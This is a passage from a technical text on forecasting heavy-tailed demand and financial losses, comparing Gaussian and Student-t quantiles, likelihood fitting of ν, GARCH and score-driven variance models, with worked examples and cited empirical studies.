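Most tests of the crossing use financial returns, with large losses in place of demand peaks. RiskMetrics, a method from the bank J. P. Morgan, forecasts each day's standard deviation and multiplies it by 1.65 to get a 95% limit on losses, as if returns were Gaussian. In *Evaluating the RiskMetrics Methodology in Measuring Volatility and Value-at-Risk in Financial Markets*, Pafka and Kondor used the crossing to explain why this method did well in tests even though returns have heavier tails than a Gaussian.

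Pafka and Kondor pointed out that the choice of level matters. A Student-t with ν = 7, whose kurtosis is typical of financial returns, has a 95% quantile of 1.60 standard deviations, very near the Gaussian quantile. Its 99% quantile is 2.54, well above the Gaussian 2.33. If returns followed this Student-t, losses would exceed the Gaussian 95% limit 4.6% of the time and the 99% limit 1.43% of the time. For the 30 shares in the Dow Jones index, over about 1,000 days from 1996 to 2000, the observed rates were 4.7% and 1.4%. A test at 95% would have passed the Gaussian but given almost no information about its accuracy at 99%.

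However, a heavy-tailed distribution can have a higher 95% quantile than the Gaussian. Pafka and Kondor also cite a truncated Lévy distribution, another heavy-tailed family, that closely fits the Budapest share index. Its 95% quantile is 1.76 standard deviations, above the Gaussian's.

In Bormetti and colleagues' Italian data, the Student-t gives a narrower interval than the Gaussian at the 95% level. The researchers fitted both families to 1,000 daily returns of the Mib30 share index and of the motorway operator Autostrade. The fitted ν was 3.22 for the index and 2.91 for Autostrade.

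| Daily loss, % | Observed | Gaussian | Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mib30, 95% | 2.01 | 1.89 | 1.61 |
| Mib30, 99% | 3.33 | 2.68 | 3.05 |
| Autostrade, 95% | 1.81 | 2.15 | 1.72 |
| Autostrade, 99% | 3.52 | 3.09 | 3.47 |

At 99%, the Student-t is closer to the observed loss for both Autostrade and the index. At 95%, it is closer for Autostrade, but the Gaussian is closer for the index, where it is 6% too low and the Student-t is 20% too low. Bormetti and colleagues call the two families substantially equivalent at 95%. This is hard to reconcile with their numbers for Autostrade, where the Gaussian figure is 25% higher than the Student-t figure and the 68% error ranges do not overlap.

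Huisman, Koedijk and Pownall (1998), in *VaR-x*, compared the two families over a range of levels. They used 486 two-week returns from January 1980 to August 1998, for the S&P 500 index of US shares and an index of ten-year US government bonds. They gave both families the measured mean and standard deviation. For ν they used the tail index, an estimate of how fast the probability of a loss falls as the loss grows. The tail index was 4.3 for shares and 7.0 for bonds. The table gives the losses relative to the mean, in millions of dollars, on an investment of $100 million.

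| Level | Shares: observed | Shares: Gaussian | Shares: Student-t | Bonds: observed | Bonds: Gaussian | Bonds: Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.33 | 4.72 | 4.36 | 2.53 | 2.75 | 2.68 |
| 96.5% | 4.97 | 5.20 | 5.01 | 2.76 | 3.03 | 3.02 |
| 97% | 5.36 | 5.39 | 5.30 | 2.93 | 3.15 | 3.17 |
| 97.5% | 5.79 | 5.62 | 5.65 | 3.05 | 3.28 | 3.34 |
| 99% | 7.52 | 6.67 | 7.58 | 3.55 | 3.89 | 4.23 |

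The Student-t gives a larger loss than the Gaussian above a level that lies between 97% and 97.5% for shares and between 96.5% and 97% for bonds. These crossing points depend only on ν, because the two forecasts have the same standard deviation, so judging which family is more accurate requires the observed losses. For shares, the observed losses are close to the Student-t forecasts, below the Gaussian at 95% and well above it at 99%. For bonds, both families overstate the loss at every level shown, and at 99% the Student-t's error is twice the Gaussian's. Huisman and colleagues conclude that the Student-t is more accurate over the whole range, but their bond figures do not support this.

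The 99% figures are all fairly uncertain, because only about five of the 486 returns lie beyond that level. Huisman and colleagues also left out the crash of October 1987 because they wanted to describe normal market conditions. That is reasonable for a bank's routine reporting, but a planner preparing for rare peaks would want to know how well each family describes such events.

They then tested forecasts on later data. Each day they used the previous year of daily returns to forecast the 99% limit on losses over the following two weeks. The data ran from January 1994 to August 1998, and losses would have exceeded a correct limit 9.64 times on average. Losses on shares exceeded the Gaussian limit 19 times and the Student-t limit 9 times. For bonds, the counts were 14 and 11.

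These counts are weaker evidence than they appear. An expected count of 9.64 at the 99% level implies about 964 forecasts, but consecutive two-week windows share nine of their ten trading days, so the test covers only about 96 separate two-week periods. One bad period can produce several exceedances, so the gap between 19 and 9 may come from a few episodes.

It is also unclear whether tail shape was the Gaussian's main problem. In GlobalCapital's *Dealing with market extremes*, the same three researchers report that losses on US shares exceeded the Gaussian limit 2.00% of the time, the Student-t limit 0.94% of the time, and a limit taken directly from past returns 2.20% of the time. The last limit assumes no family, so its failure cannot come from tails that are too thin. Perhaps a year of data was too little, or the market became more turbulent after the forecasts were made, and the Student-t's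 extra width happened to make up for it. For the British FTSE index, the Student-t limit was still too low. Losses exceeded it 1.36% of the time, compared with 2.62% for the Gaussian.

Lin and Shen (2006), in *Can the student-t distribution provide accurate value at risk?*, tested the Student-t on stock-market data and found that it improved value-at-risk estimates mainly above the 98.5% level. This fits the quantile curves, which separate slowly after they cross. In the running example with ν = 4, the Student-t adds 16 units of capacity at 98.5%, 32 at 99% and 198 at 99.9%. Lin and Shen found a larger improvement when they set ν from the tail index than from the kurtosis.

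## What fitting does to each family

Most of the comparisons so far gave both families the same standard deviation, but forecasting software normally fits each family by maximum likelihood. The two fitted distributions can then have quite different standard deviations, which changes the level at which their quantiles cross.

### The two likelihoods

Let e₁, …, eₙ be past forecast errors, each equal to the outcome minus the forecast centre. For the Gaussian, minus the log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

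n ln σ + Σ eᵢ² / (2σ²),

which is lowest where

σ² = (1/n) Σ eᵢ².

The fitted Gaussian variance is the average of the squared errors, so an error ten times the usual size counts a hundred times as much as a usual one. Every Gaussian quantile is the mean plus a multiple of σ, so a few spikes widen the interval at every level.

For the Student-t with a given ν, the corresponding expression is

n ln s + ((ν+1)/2) Σ ln(1 + eᵢ²/(νs²)),

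which is lowest where

s² = (1/n) Σ wᵢeᵢ², with wᵢ = (ν+1)/(ν+zᵢ²) and zᵢ = eᵢ/s.

This is also an average of squared errors, but it is weighted. An error of one scale has weight 1, smaller errors have slightly more, and the weight falls towards zero as the error grows. The product wᵢeᵢ² never exceeds (ν+1)s². With ν = 3 the limit is 4s², so even an enormous spike counts no more than an error of two scales would in a plain average.

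In the random-variance derivation, u was s² divided by the hour's own variance. The weight (ν+1)/(ν+z²) is the expected value of u given z. A spike has a low weight because, under the Student-t, it probably came from an hour with a large variance, and such an hour carries little information about the usual spread.

The scale appears on both sides of the equation, so the software has to iterate. *ML Estimation of the t Distribution Using EM and Its Extensions* (Liu and Rubin, 1995) describes the standard method, EM, and two extensions. EM computes the weights from the current scale, takes the weighted average to get a new scale, and repeats. *Alternatives to the EM Algorithm for ML-Estimation of Location, Scatter Matrix* (Hasannasab, Hertrich and colleagues, 2019) shows that the weights average exactly 1 at the best fit, which is a useful check on the result.

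### A hundred errors by hand

Suppose a record has 97 errors of size 1 and three of size 10, with the centre fixed at zero. The Gaussian variance is (97 × 1 + 3 × 100)/100 = 3.97, so the standard deviation is 1.99. The 95% quantile is 3.28 and the 99% quantile is 4.63. Without the three spikes, the standard deviation would be 1.

For the Student-t with ν = 3, the iteration can start from the Gaussian's 1.99. The small errors then have weight 1.23 and the spikes 0.14, which gives a new scale of 1.27. The scale then falls to 1.12, 1.08 and 1.07 before settling at about 1.06. By then the weights are 1.03 and 0.04, so each spike, with a squared error of 100, adds only 4.4 to the weighted sum of squared errors. The 95% and 99% quantiles are 2.50 and 4.83.

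If one unit of error represents 50 units of demand, the Gaussian fit has a standard deviation of 99.6, which nearly matches the running example. At the 95% level, the Gaussian planner builds 1,164 units and the Student-t planner builds 1,125. If the spikes are all upward, they reach 1,500 units and exceed both plans. The Gaussian planner's extra 39 units go unused in calm hours and prevent no shortages in this record. At the 99% level, the Gaussian planner builds 1,232 units and the Student-t planner builds 1,241, and demand exceeds both plans in 3% of hours instead of the intended 1%.

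The fitted Student-t accounts for the spikes with its tail, but the tail is too light. It gives an upward error above 10 a probability of about one in 790, while the record has three in 100. The Gaussian gives such an error a probability of about one in four million.

Increasing the spikes' size from 10 to 20 raises the Gaussian 99% quantile from 4.63 to 8.38, while the Student-t's rises only from 4.83 to 4.84. This insensitivity is useful if the spikes are meter faults, but if they are real demand, the planner has discarded most of the record's information about their size.

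### Estimating ν by likelihood

The planner could also choose ν by maximum likelihood. The table shows the Student-t refitted to the same hundred errors at several values of ν. Its last column shows how far each log-likelihood is below the best one.

| Fit | Scale | 95% quantile | 99% quantile | 99.9% quantile | Log-likelihood below best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student-t, ν = 3 | 1.06 | 2.50 | 4.83 | 10.86 | 0.65 |
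| Student-t, ν = 4 | 1.08 | 2.30 | 4.04 | 7.74 | 0.00 |
| Student-t, ν = 5 | 1.10 | 2.21 | 3.69 | 6.46 | 0.48 |
| Student-t, ν = 6 | 1.11 | 2.16 | 3.50 | 5.80 | 1.45 |
| Gaussian | – | 3.28 | 4.63 | 6.16 | 34.6 |

The Student-t, with a fitted ν of about 4, has a much higher likelihood than the Gaussian. Its 99% quantile is nevertheless lower, because its fitted standard deviation is only 1.53, against 1.99 for the Gaussian. The quantiles cross at about the 99.6% level; if the standard deviations were equal, they would cross at 97.5% and the Student-t's 99% quantile would be the higher one. A planner who builds to the 99% quantile would therefore build less after switching to the Student-t, and the record already contains three errors far above either plan.

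The data also leave ν very uncertain. A 95% confidence interval usually includes every value whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the best, so all four values of ν in the table are acceptable. Between ν = 6 and ν = 3, the scale changes by 5% and the 95% quantile by 16%, but the 99.9% quantile nearly doubles.

*Robust Regression with Student's T* (Ng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the information matrix for the Student-t, which shows how precisely ν can be estimated from a record of a given length. The next table gives approximate standard errors calculated from this matrix, for independent observations and an unknown scale.

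| True ν | 100 observations | 1,000 observations | 8,760 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 9 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 76 | 24 | 8 |

The likelihood is flat for large ν because the distributions there differ noticeably only in how often values fall far from the mean, and such values are rare. In 1,000 observations, about seven lie more than three standard deviations from the mean if ν = 10, and about three if demand is Gaussian. *Quasi-Likelihood Analysis for Student-Lévy Regression* (2023) notes that the estimate can become less stable as the true ν grows.

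The distance of a fitted Student-t from the Gaussian is easier to judge using 1/ν, which is zero for the Gaussian. The standard error of an estimate of 1/ν is roughly 1/√n whatever the true value, or about 0.1 with 100 observations. With that many observations, an estimate of ν = 10 is only one standard error from the Gaussian, and an estimate of ν = 5 is about two.

Sometimes no finite ν maximises the likelihood. Hasannasab and colleagues prove, for a centre fixed at zero, that the best fit is then the Gaussian limit, with the plain average of squares as its variance. To warn of this case, Ng and colleagues use a condition from earlier work, Σ(zᵢ²−1)² < 2n, where each zᵢ is now measured in Gaussian standard deviations. The condition holds exactly when the sample kurtosis is below 3, the Gaussian value. More than half of all samples from a truly Gaussian service would meet it, so a very large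 fitted ν is often unremarkable.

### Where the likelihood breaks down

At the other extreme, ν close to zero, the likelihood can be infinite. Fernández and Steel, in *Multivariate Student-t Regression Models*, call global maximisation "a vacuous exercise" for this reason. Suppose that m of the n observations have exactly the same value, and that the fit places its centre there and shrinks the scale towards zero. Each matching observation multiplies the likelihood by something proportional to 1/s, and each of the others by something proportional to s^ν. The product grows without limit whenever

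ν < m/(n − m).

With 1,000 distinct readings, the problem arises only below ν = 0.001, and an optimiser is unlikely to try values that small. But demand records often contain repeated values, because meters round their readings and idle services record zero. The likelihood is infinite for every ν below 1 if half the readings are exactly zero, and for every ν below 2 if two thirds are.

Estimating ν also removes some of the protection against outliers. A thesis chapter, *Robustness Properties of the Student t Based Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, proves that one observation can have only a limited effect on the scale if ν is fixed, but an unlimited effect on both ν and the scale if they are estimated together. A single large outlier pulls both down. In the hundred errors, doubling the spikes from 10 to 20 likewise lowers the best-fitting ν from about 3.9 to 2.9 and the scale from 1.08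 to 1.06, and it raises the 99% quantile from about 4.1 to 5.0. This response is still much smaller than the Gaussian's, and may be a reasonable compromise for a planner if the spikes are real.

ν is also harder to estimate when the forecasting model has many coefficients. Ng and colleagues simulated 300 observations with a true ν of 2 and fitted regressions of different sizes. The typical error in ν was about 0.35 with up to 20 coefficients and 1.45 with 60. An adjusted likelihood, which corrects for having estimated the coefficients and scale from the same data, reduced the error with 60 coefficients to 0.58. With 100 observations and 60 coefficients, the optimiser failed in two thirds of the runs, and sometimes it reported success without having found the maximum.

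Ng and colleagues also point out that a large model can fit extreme values through its coefficients, which makes its errors smaller and less heavy-tailed than the true ones. A planner should therefore probably estimate ν and the scale from errors on data not used to fit the model.

### Kurtosis, the largest observations and other routes to ν

Matching the kurtosis takes one line of arithmetic. The excess kurtosis of the Student-t is 6/(ν−4), so

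ν = 4 + 6/(sample excess kurtosis).

The hundred errors have an excess kurtosis of 16.1, which gives ν = 4.4. But the formula cannot return a value of 4 or less, however heavy the tail, because the kurtosis does not exist there. If the true ν is 3, a longer record pushes the estimate closer to 4. Martin and Arora explain that the usual standard errors for kurtosis-based estimates require moments up to the eighth, and therefore ν above 8. The method is least reliable for the tails that worry planners most, which may be why Lin and Shen had better results with the tail index.

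For the Student-t, the tail index equals ν. The usual estimate is the Hill estimator, which uses only the k largest observations. If X₁ ≥ X₂ ≥ … are the errors in descending order, then

1/ν ≈ (1/k) Σ ln(Xᵢ/Xₖ₊₁), summed over i = 1, …, k.

If the exceedance probability falls as x^−ν above some threshold, then for observations above it, the logarithm of the ratio of observation to threshold has an exponential distribution with rate ν. The maximum-likelihood estimate of ν is therefore one over the average of these logarithms. Shenoy and Gorinevsky derive the estimator this way in *Risk Adjusted Forecasting of Electric Power Load*.

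Suppose the five highest hours in the running example were 600, 450, 400, 350 and 300 units above the mean. With k = 4, the logarithms of the top four values' ratios to the fifth average 0.385, so the estimate of ν is 1/0.385, or 2.6. Its standard error is roughly ν/√k, or 1.3. A planner who used total demand (1,600, 1,450 and so on) instead of deviations from the mean would get ν = 9.3 from the same hours, because adding a constant to the values changes their ratios.

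Choosing k is difficult because a small k gives a noisy estimate, while a large one includes observations from the body of the distribution, where the power law does not hold. For a Student-t with ν = 4 and unlimited data, the top 5% of observations would give an estimate of about 2.9 and the top 1% about 3.5. Smaller k also gives better estimates in *Fast Tail Index Estimation for Power Law Distributions in R* (2020), which uses four simulated samples of 100,000 Student-t values. Few planners have that many observations, and with less data a good k is harder to identify. *Bias-corrected empirical likelihood-based inference for the tail index under heavy-tailed models* (2026) plots the estimate against k for 500 values with ν = 5, and it is hard to find a range of k where the estimate is stable. *On Tail Index Estimation based on Multivariate Data* (2014) describes methods for choosing k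 that balance noise against bias. In the hundred-error record, k = 3 gives ν = 0.43 and k = 2 gives infinity.

Even a long record may contain very few observations useful for fitting the tail. Shenoy and Gorinevsky studied 38,070 hours of load at a US utility and fitted the tail to forecast errors more than four standard deviations above zero. Their published parameters imply that only about 15 hours passed that threshold, compared with about one expected under a Gaussian. With so few hours, the standard error of the tail estimate is around a quarter of its value.

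A Bayesian planner can add a prior for ν, but *On posterior propriety for the Student-t linear regression model under Jeffreys priors* (2013) reports no consensus on which one. A flat prior, which treats all values of ν as equally likely, doesn't work because the likelihood levels off at its Gaussian value as ν grows, instead of falling to zero, which makes the total posterior probability infinite. Capping ν makes the total finite, but the result then depends on the cap. *The effects of degrees of freedom estimation in the Asymmetric GARCH model* (2019) describes estimates chosen from a grid of values that move to the end of the grid when the likelihood is badly behaved. The independence Jeffreys prior, a standard choice, does work, and it gave results close to maximum likelihood in the simulations by Ng and colleagues.

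The remaining option is to fix ν in advance. *Parameter Efficient Deep Probabilistic Forecasting* (Sprangers, Schelter and de Rijke, 2021) sets it to 3 for all its series. Ng and colleagues found that values of 3 or 4 worked well for estimating regression coefficients when the true ν was 2 and the model was not too large. But a value that works well for coefficients does not necessarily give the right tail. If demand is exactly Gaussian with a standard deviation of 100, a Student-t with ν fixed at 3 has a fitted scale of about 79, even with unlimited data. Its 99% quantile is about 1,360 units, which is 127 above the true value.

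Heavy tails also make the Gaussian's single parameter harder to estimate. With ν = 5, the standard error of the sample variance is twice what it would be for Gaussian demand, and with ν of 4 or less it is infinite. Two planners who both fit a Gaussian, but to records from different years, could therefore build quite different capacities for the same service.

### Output layers in neural forecasters

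A neural forecaster usually predicts the parameters of the distribution separately for each future step. In the satellite-traffic study by Vaca-Rubio and colleagues, the last layer of the network produces three unrestricted numbers, a, b and c, for each hour and converts them as follows:

centre = a, scale = softplus(b), ν = 2 + softplus(c).

The softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), turns any number into a positive one. Training then adjusts the whole network to minimise the log score, summed over all steps. Sprangers and colleagues also add a small constant to the scale to keep it away from zero. *ProbFM* (2026) explains that without such limits a network can produce invalid parameters and undefined distributions. *ProbFM* obtains a Student-t indirectly, by predicting the parameters of a distribution over the mean and variance. Its lower limit on one of these parameters also keeps ν above 2.

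The floor of 2 on ν ensures that the standard deviation exists, but it can still be far larger than the scale, such as 14 times the scale at ν = 2.01. A planner who needs only quantiles could omit the floor. *Physics-Informed Condition Monitoring of SiC Power Modules* (2026), a paper on wear in power electronics, requires only that ν be positive.

The same paper explains why engineers often choose the Student-t for reasons unrelated to planning. During training, each error pushes the predicted centre towards the outcome. With the Gaussian, the push is e/σ², which grows with the error, so rare spikes can destabilise training. With the Student-t it is

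(ν+1)e / (νs² + e²),

which peaks at an error of √ν scales and then declines. For an error of 10 with σ = s = 1 and ν = 3, the Gaussian push is 10 and the Student-t push is 0.39. Sprangers and colleagues had to cap the size of the updates when training with a Gaussian, but not with the Student-t.

The Student-t can cause its own numerical problems in larger models. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) lists Lag-Llama as trained with a Student-t likelihood and Moirai with a mixture of distributions. Another foundation model, Toto, first used a mixture of Student-t distributions, but *Toto 2.0* (2026) reports that this became unstable as the model grew. The new version predicts nine quantiles from 10% to 90%, an approach that *Toto 2.0* describes as standard among leading models. These don't include the 99% quantile, so a planner who needs it has to get it another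 way.

A network that predicts ν for every hour still has only one outcome for each, so it must learn ν from many hours that it treats as similar. It can account for a spike by lowering ν or by raising the scale in hours that resemble the one with the spike, and the second choice overlaps with the problem of spread that changes over time. The fit often determines the balance between the two poorly. The information matrix gives a correlation of about 0.66 between errors in the estimated scale and ν at ν = 4, so a fit with too low a ν also tends to have too small a scale. Such a forecast is too narrow at moderate levels and too wide far into the tails.

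The starting value of ν can also affect the fit. With the formula above, a network whose c starts near zero begins with ν at about 2.7, and training may not move ν far from there if the data contain few extreme values. The softplus function is also nearly flat for very negative inputs, so once ν is close to its floor, training raises it slowly.

### Signs of a bad fit

The easiest warning sign to spot is a fitted ν at its floor or cap. Values just above 2 can mean extremely heavy tails, but repeated readings or a few faulty ones can also produce them. A planner should rerun the fit from several starting values and plot the best log-likelihood at each ν. If the runs disagree on ν but reach almost the same likelihood, the data don't determine how heavy the tail is, and reporting a single ν would hide that uncertainty.

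The middle of the distribution also needs checking. On new data, the central 50% interval should contain about half of the outcomes, but in the satellite study the Student-t version's intervals contained only 13%. Tail weight cannot explain such a large miss so close to the centre, so the scale was probably much too small, or the centre was off. Raising the planning level would widen the forecast but would not correct either error.

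To check the tail, the planner can sort the errors and plot each one against the fitted quantile at the same rank. If the fit is good, the points follow the diagonal. If the largest errors lie well beyond their fitted quantiles, the fitted tail is too light, as Shenoy and Gorinevsky found when they plotted their largest load errors against a Gaussian. Both families would fail this test on the hundred-error record. Its three spikes of 10 lie beyond the fitted 97.5% and 99% quantiles of the Gaussian and of every Student-t in the table, including the one with the highest likelihood.

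## Separating changing spread from heavy tails

The fits so far did not use the order of the errors. If all three spikes in the hundred-error record came on one stormy afternoon, a Gaussian forecast that widened for that afternoon might have covered them. Before choosing a heavier tail, the planner therefore needs to know how much of the apparent tail comes from changes in the conditional spread, which is the spread expected for the next period given what is known now.

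### Calm and turbulent hours

Suppose demand is Gaussian in every hour, with a standard deviation of 1 in the 95% of hours that are calm and 4 in the 5% that are turbulent. The pooled variance is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.75, and the pooled kurtosis is 13.5, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. A planner who matched the kurtosis would fit a Student-t with ν = 4.6, although no single hour has a heavy-tailed distribution.

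If the planner uses one fixed 99% level x for all hours, it must satisfy

0.95 · [1 − Φ(x)] + 0.05 · [1 − Φ(x/4)] = 0.01,

which gives x of about 3.45. Demand exceeds this level in 0.03% of calm hours and 19% of turbulent ones. A forecaster who knows the state provides 2.33 in calm hours and 9.31 in turbulent ones. The average is only 2.68, and the risk is 1% in every hour.

The table converts this to the running example, where the pooled standard deviation is 100 units. The standard deviation is about 76 units in calm hours and 302 in turbulent ones.

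| | One fixed level | Level set for each state |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity in calm hours | 1,260 units | 1,176 units |
| Capacity in turbulent hours | 1,260 units | 1,703 units |
| Average capacity | 1,260 units | 1,202 units |
| Short calm hours per year | 2 | 83 |
| Short turbulent hours per year | 85 | 4 |
| Average size of a shortage | 164 units | 29 units |

Both plans run short in 88 hours a year, but if each idle unit costs 1 and the cost ratio is 99, knowing the state lowers the expected cost from 424 to 232 per hour. This saving is much larger than the planner could get at this level by choosing between the Gaussian and the Student-t, but it requires capacity that can change from hour to hour. If capacity is fixed for the year, the pooled 1,260 units is the right choice.

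### Forecasting the spread with GARCH

Nobody labels real hours as calm or turbulent, so the planner has to infer the spread from other information, such as recent errors. The standard model for this is GARCH, short for generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity, which economists developed in the 1980s for financial returns. Its simplest version, GARCH(1,1), forecasts each period's variance as

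σ²ₜ₊₁ = ω + α·eₜ² + β·σₜ²,

where eₜ is the latest forecast error and σₜ² is the variance forecast for that period. The coefficient α sets how strongly the latest error moves the forecast, and β sets how much of the previous forecast carries over. If α + β is below 1, the long-run variance is V = ω/(1 − α − β). With α = 0.1, β = 0.88 and ω = 200, V is 10,000, which gives the running example's standard deviation of 100.

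Even if every shock is Gaussian, the pooled errors have excess kurtosis. To see how much, write φ for α + β and z for the error divided by its standard deviation. The recursion becomes

σ²ₜ₊₁ = (1 − φ)V + φσₜ² + ασₜ²(zₜ² − 1).

The last term has mean zero, and zₜ² − 1 has variance 2 for a Gaussian. Squaring both sides and taking averages gives

E[σ⁴] = (1 − φ²)V² + (φ² + 2α²) · E[σ⁴].

The pooled kurtosis is 3·E[σ⁴]/V², so it equals

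3 · (1 − φ²) / (1 − φ² − 2α²).

This is the Gaussian limit of a formula that Harvey and Chakravarty (2008) derive for a related model in *Beta-t-(E)GARCH*. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.88, the pooled kurtosis is about 6.1, which matches a Student-t with ν of about 6. With α = 0.15 and β = 0.83, the denominator is negative and the kurtosis is infinite, even though the shocks are still Gaussian.

### Why Gaussian shocks often fall short

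Dividing each error by its forecast standard deviation gives the standardised errors, which would be Gaussian if changing spread fully explained the heavy tail. Bollerslev (1987), in *A Conditionally Heteroskedastic Time Series Model for Speculative Prices*, found that they are often not Gaussian, and replaced the Gaussian shocks in GARCH with Student-t ones. The data were 1,245 daily changes in two exchange rates against the dollar and 453 monthly changes in several US share indices.

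| Series | Kurtosis of returns | Kurtosis of standardised errors |
|---|---|---|
| British pound, daily | 4.81 | 4.63 |
| Deutschmark, daily | 4.21 | 3.76 |
| S&P 500, monthly | 4.06 | 3.89 |
| Consumer goods shares, monthly | 5.70 | 4.32 |
| Public utility shares, monthly | 5.41 | 4.08 |

Modelling the changing spread removed about half of the excess kurtosis for consumer goods and utilities, but only a sixth for the S&P 500 and a tenth for the pound. For the pound and the Deutschmark, likelihood-ratio tests favoured including both a changing spread and Student-t shocks. Adding Student-t shocks to GARCH gave a test statistic (twice the gain in log-likelihood) of 41.3 for the pound and 13.9 for the Deutschmark, both above the 5% threshold of about 2.7 from Bollerslev's simulations. Adding a changing spread to a Student-t model gave 65.2 for the pound and 101.8 for the Deutschmark.

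The kurtosis of the raw data does not reliably show whether shocks are heavy-tailed. For the pound, the fitted α of 0.057 and β of 0.921 imply a kurtosis of only 3.5 if shocks are Gaussian, well below the observed 4.81. But for the Deutschmark, with α = 0.095 and β = 0.881, the same formula gives 4.8, which is more than the observed 4.21. The raw kurtosis therefore gives no reason to assume heavy-tailed shocks for the Deutschmark, and only its standardised errors suggest them.

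Bollerslev also shows that Student-t shocks arise if each period's variance has an unpredictable part beyond the part the recursion forecasts, as in the random-variance derivation of the Student-t. A better forecast of the spread should therefore raise the fitted value of the extra parameter, ν.

A more elaborate model of the spread may not remove the heavy tail. Kang and Yoon (2007), in *Can the Skewed Student-t Distribution Assumption Provide Accurate Estimates of Value-at-Risk?*, studied the Korean share index and the won–dollar exchange rate. They compared ordinary GARCH with a version in which a shock's effects on the spread fade much more slowly. Replacing Gaussian shocks with skewed Student-t ones made the loss limits more accurate, but the slower fading made little difference.

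### How often losses exceeded the limits

Bams and Wielhouwer (2001), in *Empirical Issues in Value-at-Risk*, added one feature at a time, which helps separate the effect of each. For a portfolio of interest-rate positions at the Dutch bank ING, they forecast a limit that losses over the next 20 trading days should exceed 1% of the time. Each of about 1,700 forecasts used the previous 200 daily returns.

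| Model | Losses beyond the 1% limit |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, constant spread | 9.18% |
| Gaussian GARCH | 5.42% |
| Student-t GARCH | 2.29% |

Heavy tails cannot be the main reason for the 9.18% rate, since on their own they would raise the rate only to about 1.5% at ν = 4. The spread or the centre must have been badly wrong in many periods, and GARCH corrected part of that. The Student-t version lowered the rate further, but the heavy tails of daily shocks probably don't explain all of that drop, because the sum of 20 daily shocks is much closer to Gaussian than a single shock is. The wider limits may have compensated for other errors. Consecutive 20-day windows share 19 days, so the test covers only about 85 separate periods, and a few bad ones could account for much of the difference.

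The Student-t version also produced a higher and less precise limit. For the latest date in the data, its limit was 309 on a portfolio worth 3,000, with a standard error of 25, compared with 245 and a standard error of 9 for the Gaussian GARCH model. Even with the best model, losses exceeded the limit more often than the stated 1%, and Bams and Wielhouwer could reconcile the results with that rate only by planning to the upper end of the limit's confidence interval.

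*Standard and stressed value at risk forecasting using dynamic Bayesian networks* (2025) compared ten-day 99% loss limits for the S&P 500 from two GARCH models over 7,286 test days. Losses never exceeded the limit from the model with Gaussian shocks, but exceeded the limit from the model with skewed Student-t shocks four times, so the Gaussian model was more cautious here. Losses would have exceeded a correct limit about 73 times, so both limits were far too wide, and the comparison provides little evidence about which shape is more accurate.

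*Quantile-based modeling of scale dynamics in financial returns* (2026) ranks many models on eight series and keeps every model whose score is statistically indistinguishable from the best. For the 5% quantile, where there is a 5% chance of a worse loss, it kept Gaussian GARCH and Student-t GARCH for seven series each. For the 1% quantile and expected shortfall together, it kept Gaussian GARCH for none. This is consistent with the quantile curves, since Gaussian and Student-t quantiles are close at the 95% level and separate above it.

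### Natural gas prices

*Distributional modeling and forecasting of natural gas prices*, by Berrisch and Ziel, shows how spread and tails interact in European gas prices. It uses daily prices from 2011 to early 2020 for gas delivered the next day and the next month. The day-ahead price has sudden upward spikes, which Berrisch and Ziel attribute to unexpectedly high demand.

A Student-t fitted to the raw daily price changes had ν = 2.26 for the day-ahead contract and 2.86 for the month-ahead one, not far above 2, where the standard deviation stops being finite. Berrisch and Ziel then built a model in which the spread depends on its own previous value and on the size, rather than the square, of the latest error. The model also raises the spread by a fitted 34% on Mondays for the day-ahead contract, because news builds up over the weekend, and by 40% on the first trading day of the month for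 the month-ahead contract. With skewed Student-t shocks in this model, the fitted ν rose to 6.4 for the day-ahead contract and 6.9 for the month-ahead one. Much of the apparent heaviness of the tails was predictable variation in the spread, though better forecasts of the centre probably also raised ν.

They scored the forecasts on more than 1,000 later days by CRPS, which measures the distance between the whole forecast distribution and the outcome, so lower scores are better.

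| Comparison | Day-ahead CRPS | Month-ahead CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Best simple model: Student-t instead of Gaussian, constant spread | −4.0% | +0.9% |
| Full model instead of the best simple model | −13% | −9% |
| Full model with its spread held constant | +7.7% | +3.7% |

A Student-t with constant spread helped the spiky day-ahead series and slightly harmed the other. Letting the spread change helped both.

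Berrisch and Ziel credit the overall gains mainly to modelling volatility and heavy tails. This is plausible for the day-ahead contract but not for the month-ahead one. The month-ahead contract switches to a new delivery month on the first trading day of each month, and the full model adjusts its centre to account for this. Removing this adjustment raised CRPS by 7.1%, nearly twice the effect of holding the spread constant. They also did not test a changing spread with Gaussian shocks, so it remains unclear how much the heavy tail adds once the spread is right.

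### What happens after a spike

Suppose the running service has its usual standard deviation of 100 when demand suddenly reaches 1,600 units, an error of 600. GARCH with the coefficients above sets the next variance to

200 + 0.1 × 360,000 + 0.88 × 10,000 = 45,000,

a standard deviation of 212. The Gaussian 99% capacity jumps from 1,233 to 1,493 units. If the spike was a one-off and the true standard deviation is still 100, the excess variance shrinks by about 12% an hour. Twelve hours later the planner still provides about 1,308 units, and over the following day the service carries roughly 100 unnecessary units in an average hour.

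Student-t shocks do not fix this. In the Student-t GARCH, the variance still depends on the squared error, and the planner then multiplies the inflated standard deviation by a larger quantile. With ν = 4, capacity after the spike would be 1,562 units.

Score-driven models change the recursion itself. Creal, Koopman and Lucas (2011), in *Generalized Autoregressive Score Models with Applications*, update the variance using the score, which is the slope of the log-likelihood of the latest outcome with respect to the variance. It shows in which direction, and how steeply, a change in the variance would have made that outcome more likely. With a Gaussian likelihood, the result is ordinary GARCH. With a Student-t likelihood, it is

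σ²ₜ₊₁ = ω + α(1 + 3/ν)(wₜeₜ² − σₜ²) + (α + β)σₜ²,

where wₜ = (ν + 1)/(ν − 2 + eₜ²/σₜ²).

Apart from a constant factor, wₜ is the weight that reduced the influence of spikes in the maximum-likelihood fit. The product wₜeₜ² therefore again has an upper limit, (ν + 1)σₜ². Harvey and Chakravarty independently developed a similar recursion. The reasoning in both papers is that heavy-tailed shocks produce occasional large errors even when the spread has not changed, so a single large error is weak evidence of a change.

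For the spike of 600 and ν = 4, the weight is 5/38, or 0.13, and the next standard deviation is 129. The table shows other cases, with the same α and β in both models. (Fitted coefficients would differ somewhat.)

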